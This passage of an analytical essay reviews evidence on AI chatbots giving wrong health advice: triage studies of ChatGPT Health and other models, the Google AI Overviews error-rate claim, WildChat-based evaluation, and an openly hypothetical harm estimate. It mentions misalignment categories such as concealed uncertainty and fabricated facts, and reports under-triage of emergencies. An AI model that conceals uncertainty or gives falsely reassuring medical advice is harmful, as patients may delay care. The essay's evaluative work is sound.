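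None of the 20 categories in their appendix covers inaccurate health advice. "Mental Health" covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and "Self-Harm" covers unsafe help with self-harm or suicide. "Fabricated Facts" applies only when the model's written reasoning indicates that the information is untrue, so it excludes an honest mistake about how long a symptom can wait. The closest category is "Conceals Uncertainty", which covers replies that present uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete. It might include a reply that too confidently advised waiting a fortnight, but not one that gave the same wrong interval with caveats.

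The published accuracy figures therefore don't directly show how well the method would forecast bad health advice. A new model could give the fortnight reply twice as often as the old one without changing any of the 20 numbers. OpenAI describes the method as general enough to track any property of a model's behaviour in use, and nothing in the five steps rules out health advice. But the method still needs a grader that can identify when a symptom needs a doctor within the week.

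Checking the forecast against the rate measured after release would not reveal a bad grader, because the same grader marks the replies both times. If it misses half of the flawed replies each time, the forecast will match the measured rate, but the true rate will be twice as high. To catch this, physicians would have to independently mark a sample of the same replies, including some that the grader had passed.

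### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Only the company that runs a chatbot has its users' conversations. Researchers elsewhere can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats released without identifying details. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI's recent models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. They then compared the rates of misbehaviour in the new replies with those in real ChatGPT traffic, which outsiders could not have done.

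Williams and colleagues found that WildChat estimates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%. This accuracy is respectable for conversations two or three years out of date, but the estimates are too coarse to show whether an update has cut a failure rate by a third.

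Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most closely tied to tool use and long tasks than in the rest. A few very large errors probably account for much of this difference, since 95% of all the estimates were within a factor of about 11. The six include fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, the two categories most similar to wrong health advice. WildChat may therefore predict wrong advice about symptoms less well than it predicts ordinary conversational failures.

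Outside graders also cannot read the model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader of the fortnight reply would be less affected, because the advice to wait is in the reply itself.

WildChat is most useful to outsiders for comparing companies, since anyone can run the same conversations through every company's models. Sheahan and Carroll did so with 10,000 prompts and 15 models from four developers. An evaluator interested in health could search the collection for descriptions of symptoms and have doctors grade the new replies. The prompts would at least come from people who wanted an answer. But people who consent to publication may leave out their most intimate complaints, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations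 had no more than two user messages. WildChat also doesn't show how many people describe the symptom to a chatbot today, so an outsider who uses it to estimate a failure rate needs another source for exposure.

### Tens of millions of wrong answers an hour

In April 2026, a widely repeated claim about Google came from multiplying a benchmark's error rate by total traffic. A New York Times article, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reported that AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. These are the summaries that Google's Gemini models write above some search results. The Times had asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test them with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that OpenAI compiled. Oumi judged 91% of the answers correct in February 2026, up from 85% in October.

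The multiplication itself is correct. Nine per cent of five trillion searches a year is 450 billion wrong answers, or about 51 million an hour. TechSpot's figure of 57 million comes from rounding the error rate up to 10%. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gave a total of up to 225 billion a year, the figure that results if half of all searches show an overview.

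The 91% comes from fewer answers than the reports imply. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains that Oumi could assess only 1,609 of the questions because it needed both an overview and the exact passages the overview cited. About 137 answers, or 8.5%, were wrong. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 7% to 10%, or 41 to 57 million wrong answers an hour. The overviews that Oumi could not assess may have been more or less accurate. Even an exact error rate for SimpleQA might not apply to five trillion searches.

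Oumi's software repeated a search several times if no overview appeared, so its error rate applies only to overviews and has to be multiplied by the number of overviews to estimate how many contain errors. Estimates of how many searches show an overview vary widely. Pew Research Center found them on 18% of the searches it studied in March 2025. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports overviews for 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries entered in March and April 2026, but more than half of the queries entered were about sports. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports estimates of 43% and 48% from two web-analytics firms in July.

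| Share of searches with an overview | Wrong answers an hour, if 9% of overviews are wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% (assumed in the claim) | 51 million |
| 48% (higher estimate, July 2026) | 25 million |
| 43% (lower estimate, July 2026) | 22 million |
| 18% (March 2025) | 9 million |
| 13.7% (trending queries, spring 2026) | 7 million |

Whether people see an overview also depends on how they phrase a search. Xu and colleagues got one for 64.7% of queries that began with a question word and 9.5% of the others. They got one for 26.6% of trending health queries, but there were only 278 of these. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 HealthBench questions, which average about 44 words, and got an overview for 96.4%. Someone who types only the name of a symptom may well see no overview, while someone who describes it and asks how long to wait almost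 certainly will.

A Google spokesman said that the study had "serious holes", and that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. The complaint about wrong answers is the weaker one. Webb replies that Google prefers a fact-checked set containing about a quarter of the same questions, and that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. If mistakes in SimpleQA's answer key accounted for all three points, the error rate would fall from 9% to 6%, which would cut the total number of errors by a third.

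Webb's reply does not address Google's complaint about what people search for, because the fact-checked questions come from the same collection. SimpleQA asks, for example, in what year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. Questions chosen for difficulty will usually produce more errors than everyday searches for opening hours or the spelling of a word. Google is right on this point, though its reported reply gave no error rate for real searches.

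The true rate is not necessarily lower for every subject. In Agnoli and colleagues' test, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid for 2,065 of the questions, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made at least one such claim. This figure does not apply to all health searches either, because it covers only questions where doctors foresaw a mistake, and most people type far fewer than 44 words. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in overviews, but that figure is not a usable error rate because the pages did not mention most of those claims, and many of them may be true.

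The hourly total counts every wrong answer equally, however much harm it could do. The overview said the Marley museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986, an error that will harm few people. In Agnoli and colleagues' test, the errors physicians warned of included advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The total also includes answers that nobody read or believed. It doesn't account for the baseline either because, as The Decoder observes, Oumi did not test whether ordinary search results would have served people better.

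The total is too low in one respect, because Oumi graded only the answer to the question asked. An overview could pass while containing other mistakes. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions one that gave a baseball player's correct age at death but the wrong date.

The claim that Google shows a very large number of wrong answers still holds. If only 13.7% of searches showed an overview and the error rate on ordinary searches were a tenth of the benchmark's, or 0.9%, Google would still show about 700,000 wrong answers an hour, or 17 million a day. "Tens of millions an hour" is possible, given the overview shares reported for July, but only if the error rate on ordinary searches is close to the rate on SimpleQA, which nobody outside Google can check. The figure is close to worthless as an estimate of harm because it counts errors about museum dates and errors about drug monitoring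 equally.

Google could replace it with a proper estimate by drawing a random sample of the searches that produced overviews and having people check the answers, with doctors checking the medical ones. Outsiders can do something similar for one subject at a time. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy and found medical safeguards in only 11% of the overviews. Researchers would also need to know how often parents type each query to turn such a result into a number of people.

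## Wrong health advice and delayed treatment: the evidence

The fortnight reply harms a patient only if the patient believes it, puts off seeing a doctor because of it, and the delay makes the illness worse or harder to treat. Researchers know much more about the replies than about how people act on them, and most of their evidence comes from written cases rather than real patients.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

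In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service within ChatGPT that answers health questions. Users can upload lab results and ask for an explanation, according to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group. Two days after the launch, a team of doctors and researchers began testing its judgments of how urgently patients needed care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) describes 30 scenarios, each written in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and the other with added findings such as lab values and blood pressure.

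The team submitted each of these 60 cases in 16 variants, making 960 prompts. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played the symptoms down, and whether something made it hard to get care. The "16 conditions" often mentioned in news reports are these variants, not illnesses.

For every prompt, the model had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already used clinical guidelines to choose the right level for each case. For half of the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

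ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, meaning it advised less urgent care than the patient needed. It also over-triaged 65% of the cases that a patient could safely monitor at home. Both figures were widely repeated. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the chatbot under-triaged 52% of "true emergencies", which a reader would naturally take to mean emergencies in general.

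The 52% comes from only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. According to the study's supplement, the model was wrong in 33 of 64 replies about them, and 28 of those errors were about asthma. In all 33, the model chose C, which advised the patient to see a doctor within two days rather than stay at home.

A peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, so the team tested four more textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 cases to the emergency department. Pooling all six illnesses would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, but the lower figure is no more general, because it depends just as much on which emergencies the researchers chose. Also, 16 variants of an asthma attack do not provide 16 times as much evidence as one.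 The same reviewer pointed out that the variations hardly changed the model's answers, so the 960 tests were not really separate.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model recognises classic emergencies but misses those that are dangerous because of how the illness is likely to progress. In the asthma replies, it described the patient's continued ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The explanation fits the replies, but two illnesses are too few to test it.

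ChatGPT Health rarely made the error most like the fortnight reply. In the cases that needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, it chose a less urgent level in only 2 of 160 replies. In the cases that needed a doctor within weeks, it advised monitoring at home in 8 of 128 replies, seven of which concerned a single scenario, a low platelet count. It erred far more often towards too much care. Most patients' messages would not contain test results or measurements, and when the prompt for a harmless complaint lacked them, the model chose too urgent a level 95% of the time, compared with 34% when the prompt included them.

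The study also reports that the model's advice changed more often when the prompt included a remark from friends or family playing down the symptoms. Among the cases with two acceptable levels, 13.3% of replies differed from the model's baseline answer with such a remark and 3.3% without it. Of the 40 replies that differed, 21 moved towards less urgent care and 19 towards more. Only 3 of the 480 replies in this group fell below the lowest level that the physicians accepted. Among the clear cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark than without it, but chance could explain the difference.

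A banner pointing to a crisis line for suicidal thoughts also appeared inconsistently. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 replies when the prompt described only the patient's symptoms and history, but in none when the prompt also included normal lab results.

### The same cases answered in letters and in prose

Patients don't ask a chatbot for a single-letter reply, and they can answer its questions. A reviewer raised this before publication, and Ramaswamy and colleagues added it to the study's limitations. But they also argued that real messages are less complete than their written cases, and that the error rate in real use was therefore probably at least 51.6%.

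In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) first tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own, presented both as exam-style prompts and as messages like those a patient might write. The models scored 6.4 percentage points higher on the patient-style messages. For three of the models, the gap was far wider on an asthma attack scenario that the team tested 25 times in each format. When they had to choose a lettered answer, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 16% of replies, Gemini 3 Flash in 24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

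An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation restores triage accuracy. The current version withdraws that as a general claim because a second, more faithful study gave a different result. In that study, six models answered, in four formats, the 60 cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues had released. The table's last column covers only the four written cases behind the 52% figure, which are two versions each of asthma and ketoacidosis.

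| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated below D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Prose answers now scored worse than letter answers on the emergencies. Two AI judges converted each prose answer into a letter, and every emergency answer they rated below the correct urgency received a C. Fraile Navarro and colleagues report that these answers told patients to be seen the same day. A typical answer for ketoacidosis told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not take them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it.

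A patient who followed that advice would probably reach hospital in time, although the benchmark counts it as under-triage. The 50% and the original 52% are similar figures for different advice, because the letter C allows a wait of up to 48 hours and "today" does not. The prose answers are also risky, because they depend on the patient owning a meter, taking the reading and understanding the result.

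Doctors also disagree about the asthma case. The physician who audited the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the patient had to go to the emergency department at once. Ramaswamy and colleagues base that view on guidelines, which treat the patient's raised carbon dioxide and poor breathing test result as signs of impending respiratory failure. Only one physician did the audit, and the sample was small. But 28 of the 33 original errors were in the asthma case, so if the auditor is right, most of the errors behind the headline result were not errors.

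The replication refutes the claim that AI chatbots in general miss half of all emergencies, which is one reading of the 52%. On the original prompts, the six models sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department in all 24 runs of each version pair, and the only failures came from the asthma case without measurements. The results do not show that ChatGPT Health is reliable, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models through an API, not the app. They also used only the basic variant of each case, and ChatGPT Health had underrated the urgency of just one of those four prompts.

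The choice of model may explain part of the original result. Ramaswamy and colleagues logged the model behind ChatGPT Health as a version of GPT-5-mini, which the replication did not include. In a larger comparison, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, found that GPT-5-mini under-triaged 16.5% of clear cases when it had to pick a level, the highest rate among eight proprietary models, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.4.

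The replication also found a more worrying effect of relatives' reassurance than the original study did. Given the ketoacidosis case without lab values, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight variants that lacked the reassuring remark, but in only one of the eight that included it. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16. This shows that such a remark can stop a capable model from recommending emergency care in a clear emergency, but a result from one model and one case gives little indication of how often that happens.

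### Tests with more cases

*AcuityBench* is broader. It combines 914 cases from five collections, including hundreds of patients' posts on a Reddit forum, and uses the same four levels of urgency. Twelve models judged each case twice, once by choosing a level and once by replying as they would to a user. Another model then inferred the level from the reply.

All 12 models under-triaged more often in conversation. Averaged across the models, the under-triage rate on clear cases rose from about 12% to 24%, while over-triage fell from 18% to 5%. A chatbot whose exam answers are overcautious may therefore give patients advice that is not cautious enough. These rates do not apply to ordinary use, since half of the clear cases were emergencies, on which under-triage is the only possible error. As in the replication, a weakness of the scoring is that a model has to reduce conditional advice to one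 triage level. When two of the researchers did this by hand, they agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

Doctors also disagree about timing. Panels of five emergency physicians rated 667 of the cases, and on 217 of them, almost a third, they disagreed too much for Linzmayer and colleagues to treat any answer as correct. A tester should check that several doctors agree before calling the fortnight reply wrong.

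*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite tendency in mental health. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies (confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), and 97.1% of all their errors were too urgent. One level of the study's triage scale was for patients who need an assessment within a week, as in the fortnight example. The chatbots triaged only 19.6% of these cases correctly, but all their mistakes were towards more urgent care. Across all levels, the only errors towards less urgent care were the 23 under-triaged emergencies.

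That is good evidence that the chatbot doesn't generally tell people to wait, at least under the conditions of the test. The chatbot had instructions to perform triage, and the messages, with a median length of 564 words, each contained every fact needed to judge the case. Someone who types two lines about a symptom gives it much less information.

### What people do with the advice

A small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) suggests that patients can't tell good chatbot advice from bad, which would limit their ability to filter out flawed replies. Five physicians compared three chatbots' answers to patients' questions and saw clear differences in accuracy and in how well the answers conveyed urgency. Ten laypeople, with an average age of about 25, rated all three chatbots favourably and similarly, but so small and young a group cannot represent patients in general. Ramaswamy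 and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shekar and colleagues, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, as evidence that people follow such advice whatever its quality.

The best evidence on people's decisions, rather than their opinions of a reply, comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios as though they were the patient. They then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario.

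The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. The control group provides a baseline that tests of models alone lack. Each group supplied 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The study detected no difference between these people and the control group in choosing the right action, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

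Much of the loss in accuracy occurred in the conversation. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Each of the three models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so users were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

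The inconsistency described earlier also affected the advice users received. Two participants sent the model very similar messages describing symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

These results are only indirect evidence of uptake. Participants ignored many correct suggestions, so they presumably ignored some wrong ones too, and uptake is likely to be well below 100%. The comparison with the control group shows only the net effect of having a chatbot. If a chatbot persuades one person to wait when they should have gone to hospital, and persuades another to go when they would have waited, the average does not change, even though the first person may come to harm. To measure uptake, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive either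 the flawed reply or a sound one, then compare their choices.

The study is also too small to rule out a modest net effect. With 600 responses in each group, the difference in correct choices could be five or six percentage points in either direction.

Participants in every group, including the control group, tended to underestimate how urgent the scenario was, and only 43% of responses across the study chose the right course of action. Some people who received the fortnight reply would therefore have waited at least as long without it, so comparing the reply only with a doctor's advice overstates the harm.

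Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now at least two years old. Newer models answer medical questions better, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. Better scores on medical exam questions did not predict better results with participants. Simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, were also a poor substitute for real participants. They chose the right action 57.3% of the time, and in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten were right or all ten were wrong. Real participants varied much more, so testers cannot estimate uptake by having one model talk to another.

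The participants also had no symptoms, and their health was not at stake. Fear might make a real patient ignore advice to wait, or welcome it more. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a hospital physician's commentary on this study and the ChatGPT Health test, calls real-world triage the decisive test for such tools and judges that human clinicians are still better at it.

### What a delay costs

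Studies that use written scenarios can't measure the harm of delayed treatment because nobody's treatment is actually delayed, so that evidence has to come from medicine. *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna et al., 2020), a standard source for cancer, pooled 34 studies with more than 1.2 million patients. Each four-week delay in surgery was associated with a 6–8% higher risk of death.

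That is a relative increase. If 20 in 100 patients with a particular cancer would die within the period studied, a four-week delay would raise the number to about 21. A two-week delay would presumably add less.

The figure may not apply directly to the fortnight reply, because Hanna and colleagues studied delays in treatment after diagnosis, whereas the reply delays the first visit to a doctor. The two weeks might add to the total wait, or they might make no difference if the next free appointment is a month away. The studies are also observational. Delay would look less harmful than it is if hospitals treat the sickest patients first, and more harmful if frail patients wait longer because they need other care beforehand.

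Most people with the symptom will not have cancer, and for many of them a two-week wait causes only some worry. But two weeks is far too long for someone with ketoacidosis, which can become life-threatening within a day, or a stroke, where the damage grows by the minute. The average harm each time someone follows the advice therefore depends mainly on how many of those who wait have a serious illness and which illness they have.

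Individual cases show that a patient can ask a chatbot about symptoms, believe a wrong answer and delay treatment, which tests with invented patients cannot demonstrate. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger et al., 2024) describes a patient who relied on the chatbot to assess his symptoms and sought treatment late as a result. A transient ischaemic attack is a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply and often a warning of a stroke, so the delay put him in danger.

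A case report cannot show how often this happens, because it leaves out the people who asked the same question and came to no harm. The claim that the chatbot caused the delay also rests on a judgement about what the patient would have done without it. He might have searched the web, found something equally reassuring and waited just as long. Doctors are more likely to write up a striking failure than an uneventful consultation. The model in this case is also several generations old.

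Evidence that chatbots bring people to care sooner is about as weak. Bean and colleagues note that stories of patients correctly diagnosing themselves with a chatbot are now common, but these stories have the same faults as case reports of harm. In their experiment, GPT-4o users tended to rate the scenarios as slightly more urgent than the control group did. A randomly chosen GPT-4o user would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen control participant about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. They do not count this difference as statistically significant. Because the control group underestimated urgency, higher ratings could have helped some people.

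The over-triage seen when models were tested alone supports the same conclusion. A chatbot that sends people with harmless complaints to a doctor will also send some seriously ill people who would otherwise have stayed at home. How many of them benefit depends on how many follow the advice, and the unnecessary visits also have drawbacks.

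## A worked estimate of harm from slightly wrong health advice

Suppose that in one year 10 million people's conversations with a chatbot include the symptom and a question about what to do. The model gives the fortnight reply in 2% of them. Of the users who get it, 5% put off a visit they would otherwise have made, and for 0.1% of those the delay leads to a serious outcome, such as death or lasting disability. All four numbers are invented. Multiplied together, they give

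10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 10

That is 200,000 flawed replies, 10,000 delayed visits and 10 serious outcomes a year. The estimate doesn't count harm to the other 9,990 people who wait, who may lose some sleep or spend a few more days in discomfort. A reviewer who picks a flawed transcript at random has a 1 in 20,000 chance of picking one that led to a serious outcome, and couldn't tell from the text that it had.

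### Is ten million a plausible exposure?

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT every day. OpenAI labels the figure as global, and Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports it that way. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* wrongly applies it to Americans, and Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) wrongly applies it to US adults who use ChatGPT Health, a service that had only just opened to a limited group. The subtitle and most of the examples in OpenAI's report concern Americans, which probably explains the confusion.

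The American reading is also hard to reconcile with survey evidence. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found that 34% of US adults, or about 90 million people, ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. If the American reading were right, nearly half of them would have to ask ChatGPT about health every day. About 15% of adults, or 40 million people, ever use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor, but that figure isn't limited to daily users.

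The mistake matters when estimating harm in one country. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed a global sample of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot. About 22% of them came from the United States. If ChatGPT's share is similar, about 9 million Americans a day ask it about health, and the press version overstates American exposure more than fourfold.

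The number of people worldwide who ask ChatGPT about health has probably grown. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, from January, reports that over 230 million people a week ask health and wellness questions, and OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), from July, reports more than 300 million. Dividing a weekly count by seven does not give a daily count, because many people ask on several days. Microsoft's figure of over 50 million health questions a day is not directly comparable, because it counts questions instead of people and includes Bing searches.

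Few health questions describe a new symptom. Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah's *Health Check*, a summary of the Copilot study, reports that 10.9% of health questions ask for help with symptoms or test results. Costa-Gomes and colleagues put new or unexpected symptoms at 32.7% of that category, or about 3.6% of all health questions. If each of ChatGPT's 40 million daily askers had one conversation, and the same share applied, there would be 1.4 million conversations about new symptoms a day, or 520 million a year. An exposure of 10 million would be one in 52 of these conversations. A common symptom might account for that many, but a rare one would not.

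Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* points to a higher number. Its researchers analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by American volunteers, and classed a quarter of the health conversations as questions about a symptom or condition. A quarter of 40 million is 10 million a day, so the example would need only one such question in 365. But this category includes long-standing illnesses, and definitions of a health conversation vary. Rutgers counts 10.2% of conversations as mainly about health and 22% on a broader definition, while OpenAI counts just over 5% of messages worldwide.

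None of these sources gives the number of patients. In the Copilot study, one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions were about someone other than the user. A person who asks about the same symptom on three evenings has three conversations but can delay only one visit. If an estimate measures exposure in conversations, it must also measure uptake per conversation. Otherwise, it will count that delay three times.

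### How far off the total could be

Suppose each of the four numbers may be three times too high or too low. If all four are three times too high, the true total is 10 ÷ 3⁴, or about 0.12 serious outcomes a year, which is about one every eight years. If all four are three times too low, the total is 10 × 3⁴, or 810 a year.

The estimate reaches either extreme only if all four numbers are off by a full factor of three in the same direction. Independent errors usually cancel in part. We can estimate how much by treating "within a factor of three" as a 95% range for each number and assuming that the errors are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Each number is then as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

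Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances of independent errors add. The logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of ln 3 ÷ 1.96, or 0.56. For all four factors together it is √4 × 0.56 = 1.12, which is twice that of a single factor rather than four times. The 95% range for the total is therefore a factor of 3² = 9 in each direction, or about 1 to 90. On these assumptions, the chance of a total above 810 is roughly one in 23,000.

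The median of this range is 10, but the average is higher because the total could be 80 above the median and cannot be more than 10 below it. For a log-normal distribution, the average is 10 × exp(1.12² ÷ 2), or about 19. Expected total harm is this average, so multiplying four median estimates understates it by almost half.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the errors are independent. An analyst who thinks the flaw is serious may choose high values for every factor. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors, the 95% range widens to about 0.3 to 320. Other errors offset each other. If a team defines the symptom too broadly, it includes people with trivial complaints, so it overestimates exposure but underestimates the risk of waiting.

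### When the sickest are the easiest to reassure

Multiplying averages gives the wrong result when the factors are related, even if each average is exact, as in the earlier example of clear and vague descriptions. The error can be much larger if being ill affects whether people accept the advice. Suppose 1% of the people who get the fortnight reply are seriously ill, and they are ten times as likely as the rest to accept its reassurance, perhaps because they dread a diagnosis. Suppose also that 10% of the seriously ill people who wait have a serious outcome, and nobody else is seriously harmed.

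| | Seriously ill | Everyone else | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed replies | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |
| Uptake | 45.9% | 4.59% | 5% |
| Delayed visits | 917 | 9,083 | 10,000 |
| Risk for someone who waits | 10% | 0% | see below |
| Serious outcomes | 92 | 0 | 92 |

The sum is

2,000 × 0.459 × 0.10 + 198,000 × 0.0459 × 0 ≈ 92

Average uptake is still 5%, and the average risk among everyone who received the reply is still 0.1%, because 1% of them face a risk of 10%. But the total is about nine times the 10 you get by multiplying these averages.

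The formula for expected total harm remains correct, because it defines harm per uptake as the average among people who act on the reply. The seriously ill are 9.2% of that group, so its average risk is 0.92%. The mistake is to take the risk from everyone with the symptom, which is the figure a medical textbook is more likely to give. In general, if *u* is a person's uptake and *h* the harm that person would suffer by acting, the average of the product is

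E[*uh*] = E[*u*] × E[*h*] + Cov(*u*, *h*)

where the covariance, Cov(*u*, *h*), is positive if people with more to lose are more easily persuaded, and negative if they are less so.

Seriously ill people could well be less likely than others to accept the reassurance, since someone in growing pain may go to the doctor whatever a chatbot advises. If they were ten times less likely, the same calculation would give one serious outcome a year. This unknown alone moves the estimate between 1 and 92, about as far as independent threefold errors in all four factors. The UK trial by Bean and colleagues cannot show whether seriously ill people are more or less likely to accept reassurance, because its participants had none of the symptoms they read about.

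### Subtracting the baseline and the benefits

Suppose 45% of the people who get the fortnight reply wait two weeks. Using 45% as the uptake gives 90 serious outcomes. But if 40% would have waited that long anyway, the reply accounts for only the remaining five percentage points, or 10 outcomes.

The baseline for what people would have done anyway depends on the decision being made. A developer deciding whether to correct the reply should compare it with a sound reply from the same model. To decide whether the chatbot should give health advice at all, the developer should compare it with having no chatbot, and also count any good the other 98% of its replies do.

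These comparisons are harder to separate when the same habit produces both the flaw and a benefit. Suppose the model answers every question about the symptom in a calm, cautious-sounding style and names a date by which to see a doctor. In 2% of conversations the date is too late. But a definite date also gets some people to a doctor who would have put it off for months, and the calm tone spares some healthy people a visit, which frees appointments for others. Here is one version, again with invented numbers:

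| Effect of the style | People affected | Change in each person's risk | Serious outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late date delays a visit | 10,000 | +0.1% | +10 |
| A definite date speeds up a visit | 8,000 | −0.1% | −8 |
| A spared visit frees an appointment for someone else | 40,000 | −0.01% | −4 |
| Net | | | −2 |

In this version the style prevents two more serious outcomes than it causes. If it speeds up 4,000 visits instead of 8,000, it causes two more than it prevents. An error in exposure cannot change whether the net effect is harmful, because it scales every row equally, but errors in the other numbers easily can. If the harm of 10 and the benefit of 12 are each independently uncertain by a factor of nine, there is about a 45% chance that the harm exceeds the benefit.

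Even if the advice had a net benefit, the flaw would still be worth fixing. An engineer who corrects the late dates but keeps the style removes the harm of 10 and keeps the benefit of 12. A crude correction that makes the model send everybody to a doctor immediately would remove both and, on these numbers, leave patients slightly worse off than before.

There is experimental evidence that a chatbot's general slant can change medical care in several ways at once. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered a chatbot to randomly chosen patients at a public hospital in Sichuan before their appointments. The chatbot usually added warnings when it mentioned drugs, but when it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. Among patients offered the chatbot, the share of visits that ended in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points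 from 87%, and the share that included a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Total spending did not change.

Patients would benefit from fewer needless antibiotics but lose out if they got fewer useful drugs, and Chen and colleagues do not try to say whether patients were better off overall. They found no sign of worse health in the short term. Patients with access were slightly less likely to come back within two weeks, but that could mean that they had recovered or that they had stopped seeking care. The experiment also does not show whether a chatbot makes people delay seeing a doctor, because every patient had already booked a visit when the offer arrived.

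### Who could measure each number

A red team could measure the failure rate in a day, provided doctors had already agreed how soon each invented patient needs an appointment. If 20 of 1,000 replies recommended too late a date, the 95% interval would run from about 1.2% to 3.1%, much narrower than the factor of three assumed above. The team would need the company's logs to apply that rate to real patients.

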